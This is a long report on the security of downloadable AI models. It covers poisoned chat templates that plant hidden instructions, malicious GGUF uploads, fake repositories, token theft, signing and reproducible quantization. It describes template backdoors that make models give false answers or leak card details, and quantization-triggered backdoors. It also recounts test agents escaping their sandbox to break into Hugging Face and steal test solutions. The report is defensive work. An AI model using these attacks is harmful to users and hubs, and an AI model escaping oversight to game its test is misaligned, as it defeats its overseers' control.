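| Template | Trigger in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 90% correct on average |
| Original | Yes | Little change |
| Poisoned | No | Little change |
| Poisoned | Yes | 15% correct on average |

The wrong answers were easy to believe. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood, but with the poisoned template and the trigger it answered medicine.

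In a second experiment, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so in about 90% of cases when the address was meant to be visible and 81% when it was meant to be hidden in the page's code. Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models in four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, and found that success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. This is unsurprising, since all four engines build the model's input with the template in the file.

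The consequences are worse for an agent, a model that can use tools. In a mock online shop, a browsing agent with a poisoned template sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal. In larger tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for measuring such attacks, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases with one model, 61% with another and 19% with a third. The third model often ran out of space for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task, which Fogel and colleagues don't count as a real defence.

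They also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, where none of the scans raised a warning. The published evidence is a screenshot for one model, but the result is credible because the hub's scanners look for malware and unsafe loading code, and these templates contain only ordinary text and conditions.

A better scanner might catch such a template, although the paper sometimes suggests otherwise. Fogel and colleagues argue that static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot detect the template because the harm lies in the meaning of the inserted text. But they also describe a simple pattern that a scanner could look for, in which a template searches the user's message for a fixed phrase and then adds an instruction. Checking for this pattern would have caught both of their poisoned GGUF files. An attacker who knows the pattern can disguise it, though many won't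 bother.

Comparing the template with the one in the developer's original repository is a more reliable check, but companies often change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. According to the paper, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so a hub could probably review them all. Reviewers could read each template once, record its digest and then examine only new ones. Fogel and colleagues informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, the maker of a program for running local models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper was written.

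### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes under the name Malspark, reports finding such templates in real attacks. On 26 November 2026 he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

The account "Mir2k" had published two models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loaders ignore. On the day of the scan, it changed both chat templates so that the model began every answer with a command that extracts and starts the hidden program. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, stresses that chatting with the model doesn't infect a computer unless the user runs the command. Those who ran it gave the attacker access to their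 saved passwords, keystrokes and webcam.

The other account, "timdedid", had published three models aimed at agents. When a trigger phrase appeared, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had tested this attack in the laboratory. Nobody could recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The hidden program was in the Mir2k files before the templates changed. A user who had pinned an earlier commit would have avoided the dangerous instruction but still had the malware on disk. One of the two files stored the program in a compressed form that Düzgün says antivirus programs don't recognise.

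The report comes from one researcher, who uses it to promote his own tool, gguf-radar, which looks for hidden programs and suspicious templates. There is little independent confirmation of his findings. The iXBT article and 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, both retell them, but neither includes a separate analysis of the files. The HK01 article adds that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when the downloads stood at 2,807. The removal suggests that Hugging Face agreed with the researcher.

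The download counts are also a poor measure of harm. One person can download a file several times, some downloads probably come from automated systems such as scanners, and many people who downloaded the Mir2k models will have ignored the command. The "2400+ victims" in the report's title is therefore an exaggeration, and the text includes a warning that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

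Five in 3.27 million isn't an estimate of how many models on the hub are malicious. The scan covered only repositories that were public on one day, so it couldn't find the agent-built repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days before. It looked for hidden programs and suspicious templates in GGUF files, not for malicious pickles or Python code. It might also have missed a well-disguised template, and it would certainly have missed a backdoor in the weights.

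### Alerts and clean results in a million files

Malicious models are rare enough that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub holds a million files, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner detects 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 90 malicious files and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
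|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts, about 0.9%, flag malicious files. Ten malicious files remain among the 989,911 that passed. A clean result lowers the chance that a randomly chosen file is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000.

That is a useful improvement, but the final figure is low mostly because malicious files are rare. A user should consider a file about ten times safer after it passes the scan, which isn't very reassuring if it came from a suspicious account.

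If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless files instead of 1%, reviewers would get about 1,090 alerts, and one in twelve would be real. Actual rates may be much higher. At PickleScan's 6.3% from the test above, the hub would have over 63,000 false alarms, although the harmless files in that test weren't a random sample of the hub. Combining scanners can also increase false alarms. If five scanners each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, independently of one another, and the hub displayed the most severe verdict, it would wrongly flag 4.9% of harmless files.

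The calculation also assumes that the scanner is equally likely to catch every malicious file. A capable attacker can run a public scanner such as PickleScan on a file before uploading it, and publish only a version that passes. For files from such an attacker, a clean result is no evidence of safety. The 90% is an average over careless and careful attackers, and the ten files that remain are likely to come from the careful ones.

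### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The safetensors format can't hold code, so its files don't need a pickle scan. PyTorch has also made pickle less dangerous. Since version 2.6, its loading function by default accepts only weights and a few simple types of data, which would have blocked the pickles in the agent-built model.

Several risks remain even when the weights are in safetensors.

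**Repository code.** The repository can still include custom Python files, and the Diffusers flaws let such code run without the user's permission. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that delivered malware through a script called `loader.py`.

**Chat templates.** Safetensors models use the same kind of templates as GGUF models, but in a separate text file. An attacker can poison them in the same way, although the separate file is easier to inspect and compare.

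**Faults in the loader.** A program that only reads data can still contain mistakes. A user's report on Hugging Face, *GGUF Python Reader -- Missing Bounds Checks (DoS)*, describes a 44-byte GGUF file whose header gives an entry count of 100 million. The llama.cpp project's Python reader hangs trying to read them all, because it lacks a limit that the project's C++ reader has. Nobody seems to have reviewed the report, and the fault only makes a program hang, but similar mistakes in other programs have let attackers run code. A simple format such as safetensors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the loader still has to interpret a header that a stranger wrote.

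File scanners read weights as numbers and can't detect how the model will behave. A model with a backdoor that makes it give false answers whenever a question mentions a particular company has the same header and kinds of tensors as one without the backdoor, and no suspicious imports or known malware for a scanner to find. Finding the backdoor requires testing or analysing the model itself.

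## Names, accounts and hosts: whom a verifier must still trust

A hash or signature check is only as reliable as the digest, key or signing name the user checks against, and the user has to get that from someone. So people who agree on how the checks work still disagree about who should carry them out.

One view is that users should leave verification to the hub. Most people will never run a verification program, while a hub can check each signature once, at upload, for everyone. It also has records of when an account was opened and whether the account's name used to belong to someone else. If the hub finds a bad model, it can remove that model for all users.

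The opposing view is that users should verify models on their own computers, using a signing identity they got from somewhere other than the hub. The check then works even if an intruder controls the hub. But if that identity belongs to an attacker, the check will accept the attacker's signature.

A user who relies on the hub must trust its staff, software and security. Checking locally still requires trust in whoever supplied the signer's identity and, with keyless signing, in the login provider and certificate authority. The choice matters when one of these parties fails or when the user starts from the wrong name.

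### The fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The real repository is openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The fake's description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

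`loader.py` first printed fake training output, then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window, without verifying anything. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the command on the text-sharing site without making a new commit, so pinning the repository to one commit wouldn't have stopped the script's behavior from changing.

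In less than 18 hours the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 displayed downloads and 667 likes. All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts almost certainly inflated, and nobody knows how many real people ran the script.

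Neither a SHA-256 value nor a "verified" label would have given the fake away, since an attacker's own upload can have both. Safetensors and the `trust_remote_code` setting offered no protection either, since users started the script themselves. Other checks could have exposed it:

- **Starting from OpenAI's own announcement.** A link from the developer's website avoids the trending list and the lookalike name. This takes a few seconds and no cryptography.
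- **Comparing the complete list of files with OpenAI's.** The two scripts would presumably have shown up as extra files. Comparing only the weights could have been misleading, because an attacker can copy the real ones.
- **Requiring a signature from OpenAI.** The fake would have failed whether it had no signature or someone else's. This works only if the developer signs its models and the user knows the right identity.

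A fake page can also include instructions for checking the model's signature, with the attacker's identity already in the command. Users who copy that command gain no protection by running it on their own computers.

### Accounts that change owners

Even the correct name can lead to the wrong publisher. A Hugging Face model's name combines an account name and a model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as one from the deleted account, and programs that requested that name would download the new owner's files.

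If the original owner deletes the account, programs get a "not found" error until someone registers the name again, so somebody may notice. A transfer is more dangerous. When a company moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and requests go to the attacker's model without the programs ever reporting an error.

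Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, still listed models from deleted accounts when Saraf and Balassiano tested them. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that opened a connection to their own server. Both services deployed the model, which gave the researchers access to the environment it ran in. On Vertex AI, a green check mark beside a model meant that Google had verified that the service could deploy it, not who owned the account.

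After receiving the report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment. But Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, and in September 2025 they still considered the problem unsolved.

They recommend pinning a commit, which works well against this attack. A new owner's repository won't normally contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the attacker has uploaded the old repository's history, the user gets the original, harmless files. Few projects seem to take this precaution. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel examined 1,668 open-source projects that use Transformers and found that 99% were configured in a way that exposed them to silent substitution of the model.

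A signature check would also stop the new owner, who doesn't have the old owner's signing identity. But signing identities can change hands too. If a company lets its internet domain expire, whoever buys it can receive mail at the old addresses and may be able to log in as the old signer.

Reused names are a good argument for giving the hub a large role. A user sees the same name as before, but Hugging Face can see that a different person now owns the account, and it could refuse to release old names at all.

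### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A hub can protect users in this way only while it controls its own systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which ran hostile code on the servers that process datasets automatically. The agents then took over machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face confirmed unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It revoked the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens.

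Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents had obtained far-reaching powers.

| What the agents obtained | What they could do with it |
|---|---|
| A shared credential with administrator rights | Control several internal clusters |
| A key for signing internal identity tokens | Make valid tokens whenever they needed them |
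| A network key | Reach 181 devices on the company's private network |
| Write access on GitHub, through a compromised app | Change source code and propose changes |

The forged tokens passed signature checks because the agents had the real key. With their GitHub access, they opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) to probe the company's automated build system. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still read one object that held 136 keys.

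Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. It also found that its published container images and software packages matched their expected digests. The agents had read an internal database, but the company found no sign that they had written to it.

For models, the disclosure of 16 July reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". This sentence is narrower than it may sound:

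- It concerns changes to files, so it doesn't rule out that the agents read some.
- It doesn't cover private repositories.
- It reports the result of a search, and the reader needs to know what Hugging Face searched. For container images and packages the company used the stronger phrase "verified clean", and the comparison of digests supports it. Neither the disclosure nor noze's account describes a similar comparison for the millions of models on the hub.
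- It doesn't mean that the agents left nothing on the hub. They used public datasets to pass messages and hide data, as noze describes.

In the timeline, Hugging Face made a firmer claim that wasn't limited to public content. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary, in which Hugging Face states that the agents accessed five customer datasets with apparent links to the test, and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. But this claim comes from the victim, and noze noted that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it.

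The finding is probably correct. The agents seem to have wanted test solutions, and they had no obvious reason to alter other people's models. Altering a popular model unnoticed would also have been hard, because many people have older copies and changing the weights creates a new commit ID.

Users don't have to rely on the company's word if they saved a digest or full commit ID before 9 July, when the attack began. For a model that first appeared on the hub during the intrusion, they need a digest or signature from the developer.

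### Stolen tokens and subverted workflows

An attacker who can't break into the hub may instead steal a developer's upload token, a string that a program sends to the hub instead of a password. The attacker can then use the token to upload new files to the developer's repositories. The hub will record a new commit under the developer's account and display correct digests for the new files.

The thief can't use the token to sign files as the developer. If the thief leaves the old `model.sig` in place, the altered files won't match it. If the thief deletes it, a user who requires a signature will reject the model, but most users won't notice that the signature is gone.

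This protection is lost if the same automated workflow signs the model and uploads it, because someone who takes over the workflow can do both. Willison's *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch* summarises how security researchers got into PyTorch's workflows. They first submitted a typo fix. This made them contributors, so the system ran workflows for their later proposals without anyone's approval. They then stole credentials from some of the machines that ran these workflows.

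An attacker who controls a release machine could alter a model just before the workflow signs it. The signature would be valid and come from the expected identity. The build service could also issue a genuine provenance record, since the workflow did produce the file. Users can reject signatures from workflows on the wrong branch, but this only blocks an attacker who can propose changes and does not control the release machine.

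### Trusted Publishers

A stolen token may work for months if nobody notices the theft. Hugging Face's Trusted Publishers feature is meant to let developers upload without storing such a token. The name comes from PyPI, the main Python package index, which introduced this method in 2023. On PyPI it works as follows.

1. The owner of a package registers one workflow, in one source-code repository, as its publisher.
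2. When the workflow runs, a service such as GitHub issues it a short signed message that identifies it.
3. PyPI checks this message against the registration and returns an upload token that is valid for 15 minutes.
4. The workflow uploads the package.

An old token is useless to a thief, but an attacker who compromises the registered workflow gets a new one on every run, just as the developer does.

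"Trusted" describes the connection between the workflow and the repository. Attackers can register workflows for their own repositories as easily as anyone else. The hub also performs the check, so the feature alone gives users who distrust the hub nothing to verify.

Developers who still need stored tokens can limit what each one allows. Techzine reported that, after an earlier breach exposed secrets from Spaces, Hugging Face planned to replace its classic read and write tokens with ones that have more finely restricted permissions.

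### Misissued certificates and unwatched logs

With keyless signing, a certificate authority can also issue an attacker a certificate in the developer's name. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio, its certificate authority, accepts a valid message from a login provider as sufficient proof of identity. If an attacker takes over the developer's account or the login provider, Fulcio will issue them that certificate. An attacker who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates without any login.

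Sigstore's answer is to make misuse visible. Verifiers must reject certificates that aren't in a public log, so the attacker has to leave a record. The developer can then look for unexpected entries:

suspicious entries = log entries under the developer's identity − the developer's own signing events

If a company signed 12 models this year but finds 13 log entries, it should investigate the extra one. Each entry includes the time of signing and a digest of the signed content, which helps the company identify the fake and warn users about it.

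Sigstore leaves this comparison to the developer. If an attacker signs a model on Friday night and the developer doesn't check the log until Monday, everyone who verifies the model over the weekend will get a successful result.

Third parties also need to monitor the logs. Otherwise, according to Sigstore, misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor could go undetected. Rekor's operator could also forge a timestamp more easily within a short period than over a long one. Outsiders can make such changes riskier for the operator by saving the log's signed states and comparing them later. Signing with an ordinary private key provides no such log to monitor.

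### Revocation and replay

After discovering a theft, the developer has to stop the attacker and withdraw anything the attacker has already published. Revoking an upload token stops the attacker but doesn't withdraw those files. When it's unclear which credentials have leaked, an operator may have to revoke many at once. RubyGems, the package index for the Ruby language, revoked all its legacy API keys after a caching fault that could send one user's response to another, according to tl;dr sec.

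When a developer revokes a stolen long-lived signing key, verifiers also stop trusting the developer's genuine signatures, unless a reliable timestamp shows that they date from before the theft. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the need for revocation, but a signature remains valid after its certificate expires. To withdraw a signature, the developer has to publish a list of bad digests, and verifiers have to check a current copy. IBM's Granite command includes no such list.

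The Granite command is also vulnerable to replay attacks, in which a dishonest mirror delivers an old release with its genuine signature. That release might contain custom code with a security flaw that the developer has since fixed.

The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own trusted keys, protects against replay by putting a version number v and an expiry date in the signed information. The user's program remembers the highest version it has seen, v_last, and accepts an update only if

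the signature is valid, v ≥ v_last, and the expiry date has not passed.

The version number stops the host from going back to an older release, and the expiry date limits how long the host can hide a new one. A first-time user has no v_last to compare against and depends on the expiry date alone. Because the signed information expires, developers have to renew it regularly, even when the model hasn't changed. IBM's command checks neither a version number nor an expiry date.

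### Which checks hold when someone is compromised

The hub should check signatures for most users, because they won't do it themselves and only the hub can see when an account changes hands. But if only the hub checks, nobody would notice if an intruder changed its results. A company that deploys models can protect itself against a compromised hub with little effort by recording each developer's signing identity once, from the developer's own website, and then verifying every release locally.

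The table assumes that the user already has any reference value or identity from a reliable source. A saved digest identifies only the release it came from, so for new releases users depend mainly on signatures.

| Compromised or dishonest party | Checks that still work | Checks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a lookalike account | A link from the developer's website; a signature check with the developer's identity | The page's digests, "verified" label and download count |
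| New owner of a reused name | A pinned full commit ID; a saved digest; a signature check with the old owner's identity | The model's name |
| Mirror | Digests from the developer or the hub; a signature check, except against replay | Digests from the mirror |
| Hub | Digests and full commit IDs saved before the intrusion; a local signature check, except against replay | Every digest, label and scan result on the hub's pages |
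| Thief with an upload token | Saved digests; a signature check, if the developer signs separately | The page's digests |
| Thief with the signing key or account | Digests saved before the theft; the log, for keyless signatures that someone monitors | The signature |
| Build workflow | Digests of releases from before the attack | The signature, the provenance record and Trusted Publishers |
| Login provider or certificate authority | Saved digests; a monitored log; signatures made with ordinary keys | Keyless signatures |
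| Developer | Digests, for confirming that two users have the same files | Signatures and provenance records, as evidence that the model is harmless |

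## Converted copies: whether the evidence covers the file that runs

Developers sign full-precision weights, but most people who run models locally use a smaller copy that a third party made. The developer's signature alone doesn't protect these users, but it becomes useful evidence if someone can repeat the conversion from the signed weights and get exactly the same file.

A GGUF conversion rewrites nearly everything, so the copy's digest doesn't match any of the developer's digests. A digest comparison only tests whether files are identical, so a faithful copy fails it just as a sabotaged one does. Before they check the model's signature, IBM tells Granite users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, and a conversion fails that condition because it replaces them all.

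A converter can sign the copy, but as Liu and Tsai point out, that signature doesn't connect the copy to the developer's weights, so a dishonest converter can also validly sign a sabotaged copy. Developers could avoid this problem by making and signing the quantized copies themselves. To check a copy made by anyone else, somebody has to repeat the conversion.

### Repeating the conversion

Software distributors already do this with compiled programs. An independent party recompiles the published source code and checks whether the result matches the distributed program byte for byte. Over 96% of packages in one release of the Debian operating system pass such a test.

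For a quantized model, the calculation to repeat is

copy = Convert(source weights, recipe, importance matrix, other parts; build)

The recipe sets each tensor's precision, and the importance matrix holds the statistics from the sample text. The other parts are the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. The verifier accepts the published copy if repeating the conversion produces a file with the same digest.

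Liu and Tsai measured how many popular copies come with enough information for this. They chose one file from each of the 198 GGUF repositories in their sample of the 200 most downloaded, preferably a file of the common 4-bit type Q4_K_M. They read the file's header and the model card, and counted the copy as verifiable only if they could find the source weights, the software version, the importance matrix (if the converter had used one) and a record of the build environment.

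| What the repositories provided | Number out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Everything needed to repeat the conversion | 0 |
| Source weights and any importance matrix, counting weights in the base model's repository | 148 |
| The same, counting only full-precision GGUF files in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, named on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used for the conversion | 0 |

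The figure of 148 is an upper limit because a fine-tuned model's base model is its parent, which may not be the model the converter started from.

The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file header could have passed. Publishers could still have put the information on their model cards, but a search of all 198 found only a few build options, on one card. Liu and Tsai warn that their result doesn't mean the files can't be reproduced. A verifier can try likely builds until one gives a match, and at least three of the 198 files can be reproduced that way.

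### Eight files and two missing settings

They then tried to reproduce eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. The publisher, bartowski, had published the full-precision files and importance matrices and stated which llama.cpp release was used. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files.

Two missing settings explained most of the failures. The first was the recipe, which sets the type of each tensor. A card might list the type as "Q4_K_M" when the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M preset does. A verifier can copy the recipe from the published file's header, which lists the type of every tensor. The second setting, floating-point contraction, controls how the compiled program rounds some calculations.

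| What Liu and Tsai used | Matches on x86 | Matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Card and recipe, default build | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Card and recipe, contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

x86 is the processor type in most PCs, and the arm64 machine was an Apple computer. The default x86 build didn't use contraction, which is why turning it off made no difference there. A match means that all the tensors had identical bytes. The comparison left out the metadata, because the software writes a local file path into it.

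Two of the 8-bit files failed on arm64 because one tensor in each contained blocks of zeros that the two processor types store as different bytes. The difference is harmless because the values are the same. The 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model failed everywhere. Its older llama.cpp release adapts the conversion code to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and none of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried gave the publisher's result.

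Seven out of eight is a best case, since this publisher discloses more than most. But the recipe problem extends across its range of models. For the smallest Qwen model, they reproduced none of the 23 published versions from the model card, and all 23 once they had the recipes. They also reproduced both files of an IBM Granite model from the same publisher.

These trials started from the publisher's full-precision GGUF file, which isn't what the developer released. For one other model, Liu and Tsai also repeated the earlier conversion from the developer's safetensors files and got identical bytes. Reproducing both steps would make a developer's signature on the original weights evidence about the quantized copy as well.

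The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. When it was recomputed from the sample text linked on the card, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just name the sample text.

### How a compiler setting changes stored weights

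Liu and Tsai confirmed an explanation that a llama.cpp contributor had already given for why two honest conversions can differ.

1. **The computer rounds.** It keeps a limited number of digits. To work out a × b + c, it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or use a combined instruction that rounds only at the end. Contraction means that the compiler chooses the combined instruction. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 in two steps, but 0.0088 in one.
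2. **The software picks a scale.** For each block of weights, it tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. If two scales are almost equally good, the tiny rounding difference can decide between them.
3. **The new scale changes the codes.** Suppose a weight is 0.349. With a scale of 0.100, the nearest code is 3, which stands for 0.300. With a scale of 0.099, the nearest code is 4, which stands for 0.396.

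Most changes are much smaller than in this example. About 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit model differed between the two arm64 builds. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference indistinguishable from zero in this measurement.

With contraction off, x86 and arm64 produced identical files for all four quantization types in this test. The contributor has proposed turning contraction off by default in llama.cpp, but the project hadn't accepted the change by September 2026. The change seems well worth making because it reduces quality so little.

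### What a complete conversion record contains

The Coalition for Secure AI wants signed claims to provide a verifiable record of a model's origin and transformations. For a GGUF copy, that record needs more detail than the existing formats require:

- the digest of the full-precision weights that the converter used
- the type of every tensor, not just a name such as "Q4_K_M"
- the importance matrix itself and its digest, or a statement that the converter didn't use one
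- the tokenizer, chat template and metadata
- the llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting.

Sharif's draft standard includes a digest of the quantization program. As Liu and Tsai note, the digest identifies the program but doesn't show someone with a different computer how to build an equivalent one. SLSA's provenance format has room for all these details but doesn't require any of them.

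The converter would sign the record, and independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log. Ordinary users could then look up the result without converting anything. They would need at least one of those parties to be honest and competent. No large service of this kind exists yet, but the tool ggufpacker already produces repeatable conversions, with published evidence that different machines got the same result.

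### When the rebuilt copy doesn't quite match

Without such a record, a verifier could convert the model on an ordinary machine and accept small differences from the published copy. Liu and Tsai tested whether this would catch a dishonest converter. They measured the change in each weight relative to σ, the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor:

change = |published weight − rebuilt weight| / σ

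Among the weights that differed between honest builds, the median difference was 0.014. Moving a 4-bit code up or down by one step usually changed a weight by about 0.27, so only weights that changed by more than 0.1 were counted.

This worked fairly well for edits scattered at random. But honest builds also produced some changes above 0.1, affecting between 0.018% and 0.19% of weights depending on the pair of builds. A verifier who doesn't know which build the publisher used has to tolerate the higher figure. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that allows about two million one-step edits.

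An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. To predict the next word, the model gives each candidate token a score:

score = h₁e₁ + h₂e₂ + … + hₙeₙ

The h values describe the text so far, and the e values are the stored weights for that token. If every edit to an e value has the same sign as the matching h value, each edit raises the score, so many tiny edits can add up to a large change.

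Liu and Tsai did this with a single token's weights, which were stored in a 6-bit format with smaller steps. No edit exceeded 0.1. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack succeeded on two of three prompts and changed only the next token, so it falls well short of a useful backdoor. But it shows that counting large changes can't guarantee that a copy is faithful.

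Checking random blocks is another tempting shortcut. Suppose that m of a model's N blocks contain altered weights, and that a verifier recomputes k blocks at random and looks for exact matches. The chance of missing every altered block is about

(1 − m/N)^k

For 100 altered blocks among 1,000,000, a 95% chance of detection requires

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

| Altered blocks out of 1,000,000 | Checks for 95% detection |
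|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

The last row uses the exact calculation, because the approximation allows the verifier to pick the same block twice. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so finding 100 altered blocks would take roughly 810,000 checks. The verifier would probably also have to download all 14 GB of the source weights to confirm that they are the signed ones, so it would be simpler to repeat the whole conversion.

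### Originals that misbehave only after quantization

An exact match shows that the converter followed the recorded steps, but not that the inputs were harmless. The converter may have chosen a misleading importance matrix or added a poisoned chat template, and repeating the conversion will reproduce the effects of either. The original weights may also be malicious.

The hardest case is an original that behaves well until someone quantizes it. Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrated this with GGUF in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Their attack works because quantization rounds many slightly different weights to the same code. They first trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move while probably keeping its code. They then trained the full-precision model to behave well again while keeping each weight within its range. When an honest third party quantizes that model,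 the bad behaviour returns.

They attacked Llama-3.1-8B in three ways, each with its own altered model. These are the results for Q4_K_M.

| Measure | Unaltered model | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

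At full precision, the altered coding model looked safer than the unaltered one and scored almost the same on a general-knowledge test (65.7% against 65.9%). A single altered model could target nine GGUF types at once. The attack may be harder to carry out than these results suggest, because Liu and Tsai couldn't get the published code to work in a preliminary run on a smaller model.

Checking the signature or repeating the conversion would not reveal this attack, because the malicious developer released those weights and the converter converted them correctly. Users face little risk if they have good reason to trust the original developer, but they lack that protection when they download a quantized version of an unknown person's fine-tuned model.

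Testing the original isn't enough either. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who relies on a company testing a model at full precision before its staff quantize it on their own hardware. The company should test the quantized copy it will run.

There are also ways to repair a suspect model. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing could restore safe coding behaviour. The right amount varied between models, and too much made them worse. *ReQOR* (2026) instead uses the full-precision model's good behaviour as a reference for repairing the quantized one. Such repairs also change the conversion, so anyone who makes one has to record it for others to reproduce the result.

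### Hugging Face's conversion service in 2024

Some conversions happen on a shared service, which gives an attacker one target instead of many. Hugging Face runs a service that converts pickle weights to the safer safetensors format and then proposes adding the new file to the model's repository. In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the service loaded pickles unsafely, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it.

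HiddenLayer tested this on the live service and received a web request from the machine. It also found that the service kept the access token of its bot, SFconvertbot, where such code could read it. An attacker with the token could have used the bot's name to propose changes to any public repository. In a test on its own copy of the setup, HiddenLayer showed that malicious code could stay active and alter other people's models as they came through.

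HiddenLayer didn't take the bot's token or alter anyone's model, and it found no sign that anyone else had. But the bot had already made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted some. Its standard message to owners, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, describes the new file as "equivalent" to the old one. The conversion script compared the sizes of the two files and rejected differences above 1%, but HiddenLayer's malicious model switched that check off.

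Such a conversion normally leaves every weight unchanged, so owners can check it much more easily than a quantized copy. They can open the original and converted files on an isolated machine and compare the tensors. The service's Hugging Face page listed it as still running in March 2026. Staff had updated the conversion script about two months earlier, but the update's title, "Update convert.py", doesn't indicate whether it fixed the flaw.

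### From storage to a server

Companies often run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) identifies four routes by which weights reach a server through KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes.

| Route | Software that fetches the model | Reusable copy on the machine | A check before startup can fix the exact bytes |
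|---|---|---|---|
| Container image running beside the model server | Container software | Yes | Yes |
| Container image attached as a read-only folder | Kubernetes | Yes | Yes |
| Container image fetched by KServe | KServe's downloader | No | No |
| Files from cloud storage or a hub | KServe's downloader | No | No |

Kubernetes can refuse to start a program that breaks a company's rules. If the model is in a container image that Kubernetes fetches, a rule can require a particular digest or a valid signature. Current tools need special configuration to apply such a rule to an attached image.

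With the other two routes, KServe downloads the model after Kubernetes has approved the program. If the approved address names a branch, the files can change before the download starts, as in the Diffusers attack. According to Kliukovkin, downloading from storage or a hub is the most common arrangement, so most models on these servers arrive unchecked.

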